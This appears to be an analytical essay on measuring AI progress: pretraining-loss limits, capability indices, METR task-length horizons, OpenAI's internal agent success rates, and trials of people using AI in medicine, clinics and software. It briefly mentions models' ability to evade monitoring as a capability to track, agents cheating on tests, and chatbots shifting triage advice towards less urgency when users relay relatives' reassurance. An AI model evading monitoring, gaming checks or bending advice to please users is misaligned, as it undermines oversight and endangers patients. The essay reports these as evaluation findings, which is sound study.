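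Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. A company that splits the passage into 200 tokens gets an average loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 250 gets 0.56 and appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would also have to test on the same text.

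Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists them. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to solve problems and follow instructions. A developer can shift the number by changing its training or the test format. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

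Kaplan's evidence for the first drawback uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which combines internal and public benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how Anthropic applied this version in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their index values were 130, 133 and 140. The differences between OpenAI's models were larger.

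| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Kaplan therefore wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. He also proposes sharing data with OpenAI and other developers. This would make it harder to stay under a limit by improving only what the limit doesn't cover. An index like the ECI would still need extra rules before anyone could use it to enforce a limit, because values can shift when Epoch or Anthropic adds new models and tests. A revision could put a company over the limit, or back under it, without the company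 having changed anything.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI assistance doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

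A threshold of this kind depends on the units used to measure progress. If an index rises by 15 points every year, progress is steady on that scale, but the same models improve faster each year on a scale that doubles with every 15 points of the index. Measuring pace by the time taken to reach a given level avoids this problem. If AI assistance lets a company reach in six months a level that it would otherwise have reached in twelve, the pace has doubled on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. But the company has to estimate the twelve months, because it can't observe how long it would have taken without the assistance.

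General measures can also miss a model that is dangerous in one field. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its domain. Existing company frameworks mostly name particular dangerous capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one way to test for them. Novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is a direct estimate of how much the model would help, which no general index can provide.

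## Task length as a yardstick, checked against work inside AI laboratories

An index value of 150 means little without other models' values for comparison. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in a unit readers already know, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, used a rate of 50%.

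METR's famous chart shows these horizons rising exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development. But the chart is based on test tasks. OpenAI and Google have since published data on how agents do at real tasks inside the companies, where the horizons look far shorter.

### How METR turns attempts into hours

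METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long.

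Each AI agent then tries each task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. The suite METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

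Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, and $\beta$ sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The two horizons are therefore

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - 1.39)/\beta}$$

For example, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. These two points determine the whole curve, with $\alpha \approx 4.01$ and $\beta \approx 0.565$, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

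| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The half-minute figure is only what the formula implies, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks must be for near-certain success.

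The method works only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. When METR announced the measure in March 2025, it reported that human time strongly predicted this difficulty. It attributed the relationship to agents having more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

### What a horizon of a week does not mean

A model's 50% horizon of a week refers to how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

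The model's chance of success also varies across week-long tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours had a curve with the same slope, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours.

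The week is also based on how long a newcomer would take. METR's contractors, like the AI, start with no knowledge of the project. An engineer who has looked after a billing system for years might need an hour to fix a fault that takes a contractor all day, most of it spent reading code. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or freelancer could do in the time, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long the tasks would take people who do equivalent work every day.

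METR distinguishes a week-long task from a week of work. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Many employees rarely do long tasks in METR's sense, which are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can make sense of.

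Finally, the tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but are very different in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

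GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from the news site The Information. METR's headline horizons are usually the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, so the one-week figure probably is too.

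A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold annually. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she was calling this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the reported week is right, progress has been close to the top of the range she thought likely, although METR has changed the tasks since her forecast.

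### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

To measure a horizon of a week, METR needs tasks of about that length, and it has always had too few. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite and found that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

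Saturation makes the margins of error very wide. When a model solves almost every task, the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on its results on a handful of the longest tasks. METR put this horizon at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November suite should help, but only if METR knows how long people take to complete them.

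Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since it can mean paying four engineers for a week each, and some of them will fail. Even in the older suite, METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. Cotra notes that the long tasks were more likely to rely on these estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are because slow people who give up aren't counted. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

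The trend is more reliable than the level. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would distort the trend. If tasks listed at 40 hours took 20 and the short ones were right, the latest horizon would lose one doubling, or about 3.6 months of apparent progress, while the earlier ones would not change. ErnestScribbler suspects an error of this sort, because METR may have given its harder tasks to better engineers, but needs more data from METR to test it.

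The curve also assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible function of $\log_2 t$, shared by 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably, and GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

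Even with perfect timings, the tasks would differ from ordinary work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole. Code may pass every test and still be rejected by any colleague because it ignores how the rest of the project works or is impossible to maintain.

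### Research that no program can grade

AI models have improved rapidly at coding and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers, which lets developers train them by trial and error. METR's original tasks also needed automatic checks, so a suite of such tasks will tend to contain the kind of work at which models have improved most.

The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. News accounts differ on the quality of the designs. Newsroom America reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Perhaps a design can be barely acceptable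 without being one METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement over a whole research project. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

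This design helps because the agent couldn't look up the answer and the reviewers had spent months on exactly the same question. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the results to poor judgement about what counts as publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to back out of dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, finished early and spent less than half of their budget for AI use. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times but never got an acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the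 human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between model and harness probably didn't cause them.

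The rejections are consistent with METR's chart. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have only about an 11% chance of completing a project that takes people 500 hours, or about three months. Two failures out of two would be the most likely result. The study is more useful for showing how agents fail. Engineering, which METR's suite mostly tests, was not what held the agents back.

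### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily enough to provide a record of real work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

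OpenAI estimated how often these agents succeed by having an AI classifier examine researchers' requests. It grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

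The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The words "under human direction" matter because METR's tests count only success without help. If an agent succeeds on 60% of long tasks but needs help with half of those successes, it succeeds alone on only 30%.

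The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), allows a closer comparison because it gives the rates at which agents completed tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the percentages in the first two rows below. The horizons in the last two rows are rough estimates, calculated from those percentages by running METR's curve through the middle of each time band.

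| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success alone, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A 40-hour week is about 18 times the 50% horizon for October. That horizon is reasonably stable, because 46% is close to 50%. The 80% horizon is much more sensitive to small changes in the two October rates. It would be about 25 minutes if they were 47% and 34%, and about 9 minutes if they were 45% and 36%.

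The choice of success rate also changes how fast agents seem to be improving. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the implied 80% horizon barely changed.

Success depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded alone at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. The same agents would average 52% if researchers made equal numbers of both requests, and about 39% if they made three coding requests for every monitoring request.

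Researchers find the agents worth using despite these failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them.

### Horizons 33 and 41 times as long

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these records with benchmark results. The internal data came from OpenAI's November report and from Google's model card (the document describing a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark results, Naam inferred METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the relationship between the two measures. All the comparisons are at 80% success.

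| Benchmark or forecast | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred horizon of matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* forecast | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred horizon of the best model on 1 September, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). The OpenAI figure is within the range implied by the two time bands. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the matched models have inferred horizons of a little over six hours.

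Those six hours look plausible, because a model with a 50% horizon of a week and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours. The 26.7-hour figure is harder to believe, at least for Astra, because it would make Astra's 80% horizon two-thirds of its 50% horizon, whereas GPT-5's was less than a fifth. The best model on 1 September may also have come from a different company, in which case its benchmark score can't be compared fairly with the work of OpenAI's or Google's agents. The *AI 2027* row measures the error of a forecast by a group that expects very fast progress, and has no bearing on whether benchmark scores carry over to real work. The 33 and 41 are therefore the ratios to take seriously.

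One of the three objections Naam takes up is that the Epoch index might not be the best starting point. This is fair, because the index has no natural unit and the conversion extends into a range where METR called its own measurements unreliable. But the gap doesn't depend on the index, since METR's reported week and the success rates in OpenAI's two time bands alone give an 18-fold gap at 50% success.

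Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and there is some evidence for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic had grown about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Anthropic staff informally estimated the gain to their own work at about twelvefold. But the growth figure comes from another benchmark index, and Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. Even if Anthropic's agents do far better at real work, the objection can't explain the 33 or the 41, which come from comparing the inferred horizons of matched models with how agents perform at OpenAI and Google.

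The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR wants every task in its suite to be solvable, but a researcher may ask for a fix to a problem that has none, or for an experiment that the available computers can't run. If a fifth of requests were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. Removing those requests from the October figures would raise the implied 80% horizon from about 16 minutes to about 44, or to about 26 if a tenth were impossible. The effect is much larger at 80% than at 50%, and could explain part of the slow growth of the 80% horizon, since impossible requests remain impossible as agents improve.

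METR and OpenAI also get their human task times differently. METR mostly times contractors who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for each request. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know their code, a task in its two-to-four-hour band might take a METR contractor a full day. The same agent would then have a much longer horizon on METR's scale than on OpenAI's.

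### The size and direction of the gap

If contractors needed three times as long as OpenAI estimated, the 33-fold gap would fall to 11-fold. If a fifth of the requests were also impossible, it would fall to about fourfold. Both assumptions are reasonable, and other reasonable ones could put the gap anywhere from a few times to a few tens of times.

Some differences may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers presumably give agents only the tasks they expect them to do well. OpenAI also left out uncertain outcomes, and the tasks hardest to classify may well need the most judgement. But researchers may step in because they have changed their minds, and the agent then gets no credit for a task it could have finished alone.

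The direction of the gap is much less doubtful. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more checkable. METR had also found that models do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, well before anyone published internal success rates.

Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster than its size. A constant gap delays the forecast by a fixed time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons on real work would reach any given length about seven months after benchmark horizons if the gap were fourfold, and about 18 months after if it were 33-fold. But if horizons on real work double only every five months, as OpenAI's figures imply at 50% success, the gap will nearly double each year and the delay will keep growing. OpenAI's figures cover only two time bands at two dates, which is too little to establish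 that rate, especially since its researchers were giving their agents harder work as the year went on.

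## Trials and field studies with people using the system

Benchmarks usually leave out the user, so measuring how much a system helps people requires tests with people. In OpenAI's internal records, researchers had stepped in during more than half of the longer tasks their agents completed. Most people who use AI are involved even earlier. They choose what to ask and supply or leave out facts, then check the answer and sometimes ignore it.

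### The score alone, the score together and the gain

A system's score alone shows what it does without a user. A person's score with the system shows what the two achieve together. The gain compares that with how the person would have done anyway:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score with the system} - \text{score by the person's usual method}$$

This formula does not include the system's own score. Suppose an AI model gets 95% of tax questions right. A tax adviser who gets 90% right unaided and 92% with the model gains two points. A shopkeeper who goes from 50% to 70% with the same model gains twenty points, but still does worse than the adviser. An employer who wants to equip staff with the model needs to know how much it improves their results, while the model's own score is enough for one who wants to automate the work.

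### Members of the public with medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes a trial that measured all of these quantities. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

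| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. Using a model made no significant difference to the choice of action, which about 43% of participants got right overall. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, and they were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency.

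The table shows two losses. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because they had less information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and the participant supplied more in only seven of these. Second, participants failed to use many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

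The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the results of people using that model. The scores and results were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Tests with AI-simulated patients in place of the participants did not predict the problems much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

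The participants acted out a script for £2.25. Real patients may try harder and can answer questions about symptoms that a script leaves out, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial used models from 2024, so it does not show how people would do with current ones.

Two studies tested later models working alone. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was also much more likely to change if the prompt mentioned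 that friends or family had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A user who repeats a relative's reassurance could get worse advice, although neither study measured what users would do with the advice.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, had better results with AI Consult, an assistant that gives feedback without being asked. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult checks it in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version gave feedback only when someone clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

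*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 48% with it and 55% without.

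OpenAI funded the study and several of its staff co-wrote the paper, but the blind ratings make the result more credible. A bigger concern is that the doctors judged written records. If the tool led officers to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

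The benefit also depended on work that benchmarks don't measure. In the first month, officers with the tool left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those without it. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. It also coached them to write notes during the visit, because feedback is of little use once the patient has left for the pharmacy. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, which can be better at difficult health questions, because officers needed answers within seconds.

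*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later and larger test of patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

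The trial did not establish a benefit to patients' health, but experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and if only 2% of treatments fail, even a perfect assistant can't prevent many failures. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

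Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 completely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their decision was unjustified in 716. This time there were no extra incentives to use the tool. A model with a higher benchmark score might have written better alerts, but they would not have helped patients whose officers dismissed them.

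### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial in software found that AI made people slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report on an experiment that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. METR measured the change in time as

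$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They actually needed 119, and afterwards they believed it had been 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61.

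Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with the projects also contributed to the result. Someone who has maintained a program for five years already knows where the fault probably is, so an assistant has less to add. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

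The finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, even after many hours of use, which is a problem for surveys that rely on such judgments. METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, and called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

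METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

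Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the remaining seven show a saving of only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Timing tasks also became harder, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so the result is better read as a test of how large the bias could be than as an estimate of the true effect. METR believes developers were gaining more from AI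 in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are weak evidence of how much more.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

An AI system with a high coding score may not save much time, partly because somebody has to approve its code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

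Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had adopted. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. The average gap between the test score and the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points.

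Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something else or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Automated tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI notes about tests written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found valid solutions among the failures for only one of 27 problems.

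A score of 60% on this benchmark did not mean that maintainers would accept 60% of a model's solutions as submitted. The comparison does not show how much of a model's work would eventually be usable, because the models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

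### Whether higher-scoring models help people more

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher score will also bring the larger gain. A US export control directive provided a test of this in 2026. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

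Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers propose changes in pull requests and someone with authority over the project merges them. Hua compared the share of requests merged within a week during periods with and without access to Fable 5, using 8,908 developers who had never used it to account for other changes over the same period. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The number of requests merged per week didn't change significantly either.

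These results are weaker evidence against benchmarks than the title suggests, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users got 92.7% of their requests merged within a week. Before the upgrades, more than four in five of the developers who switched had every request merged. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Such a merge mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished, which is a much less demanding standard than the review in METR's study. The merge rate could have stayed the same even if Fable 5 let developers write better code, attempt harder changes or finish earlier in the day.

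Hua makes it less likely that an 11-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro produces a large increase in finished changes. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because after access returned, only 27% of the users' requests named Fable 5.

Experiments that randomly assign people to models can measure the gain more directly. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers worked with one of seven models through chat or code autocomplete. Models with better benchmark results made programmers more productive, but differences in productivity were not proportional to differences in score. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, which is a reason for caution about ratings based on user preference.

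Two larger experiments covered 13 models each, but they related the gains to training compute and release date instead of benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 300 professional translators. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, so a model's value to an employer can depend heavily on how skilled its staff are.

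A second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. Access to any AI model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using older ones. Merali suggests that users stop once the result seems good enough. Participants received the same bonus for a grade of 5 as for a 7, but the average was below 4, so most still had a financial reason to do better.

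Participants in that experiment also gained far less on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But they used a chat window with few tools, and current agents can do much of this work themselves.

| Study | Models | People and work | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The RealHumanEval* | 7 | 243 programmers | Coding benchmarks | Higher scores, more productivity, but not in proportion |
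| Merali, translation | 13 | 300 translators, 1,800 tasks | Training compute | Faster and better work |
| Merali, office work | 13 | Over 500 professionals in three fields | Compute and release date | Faster work, no better with newer models |
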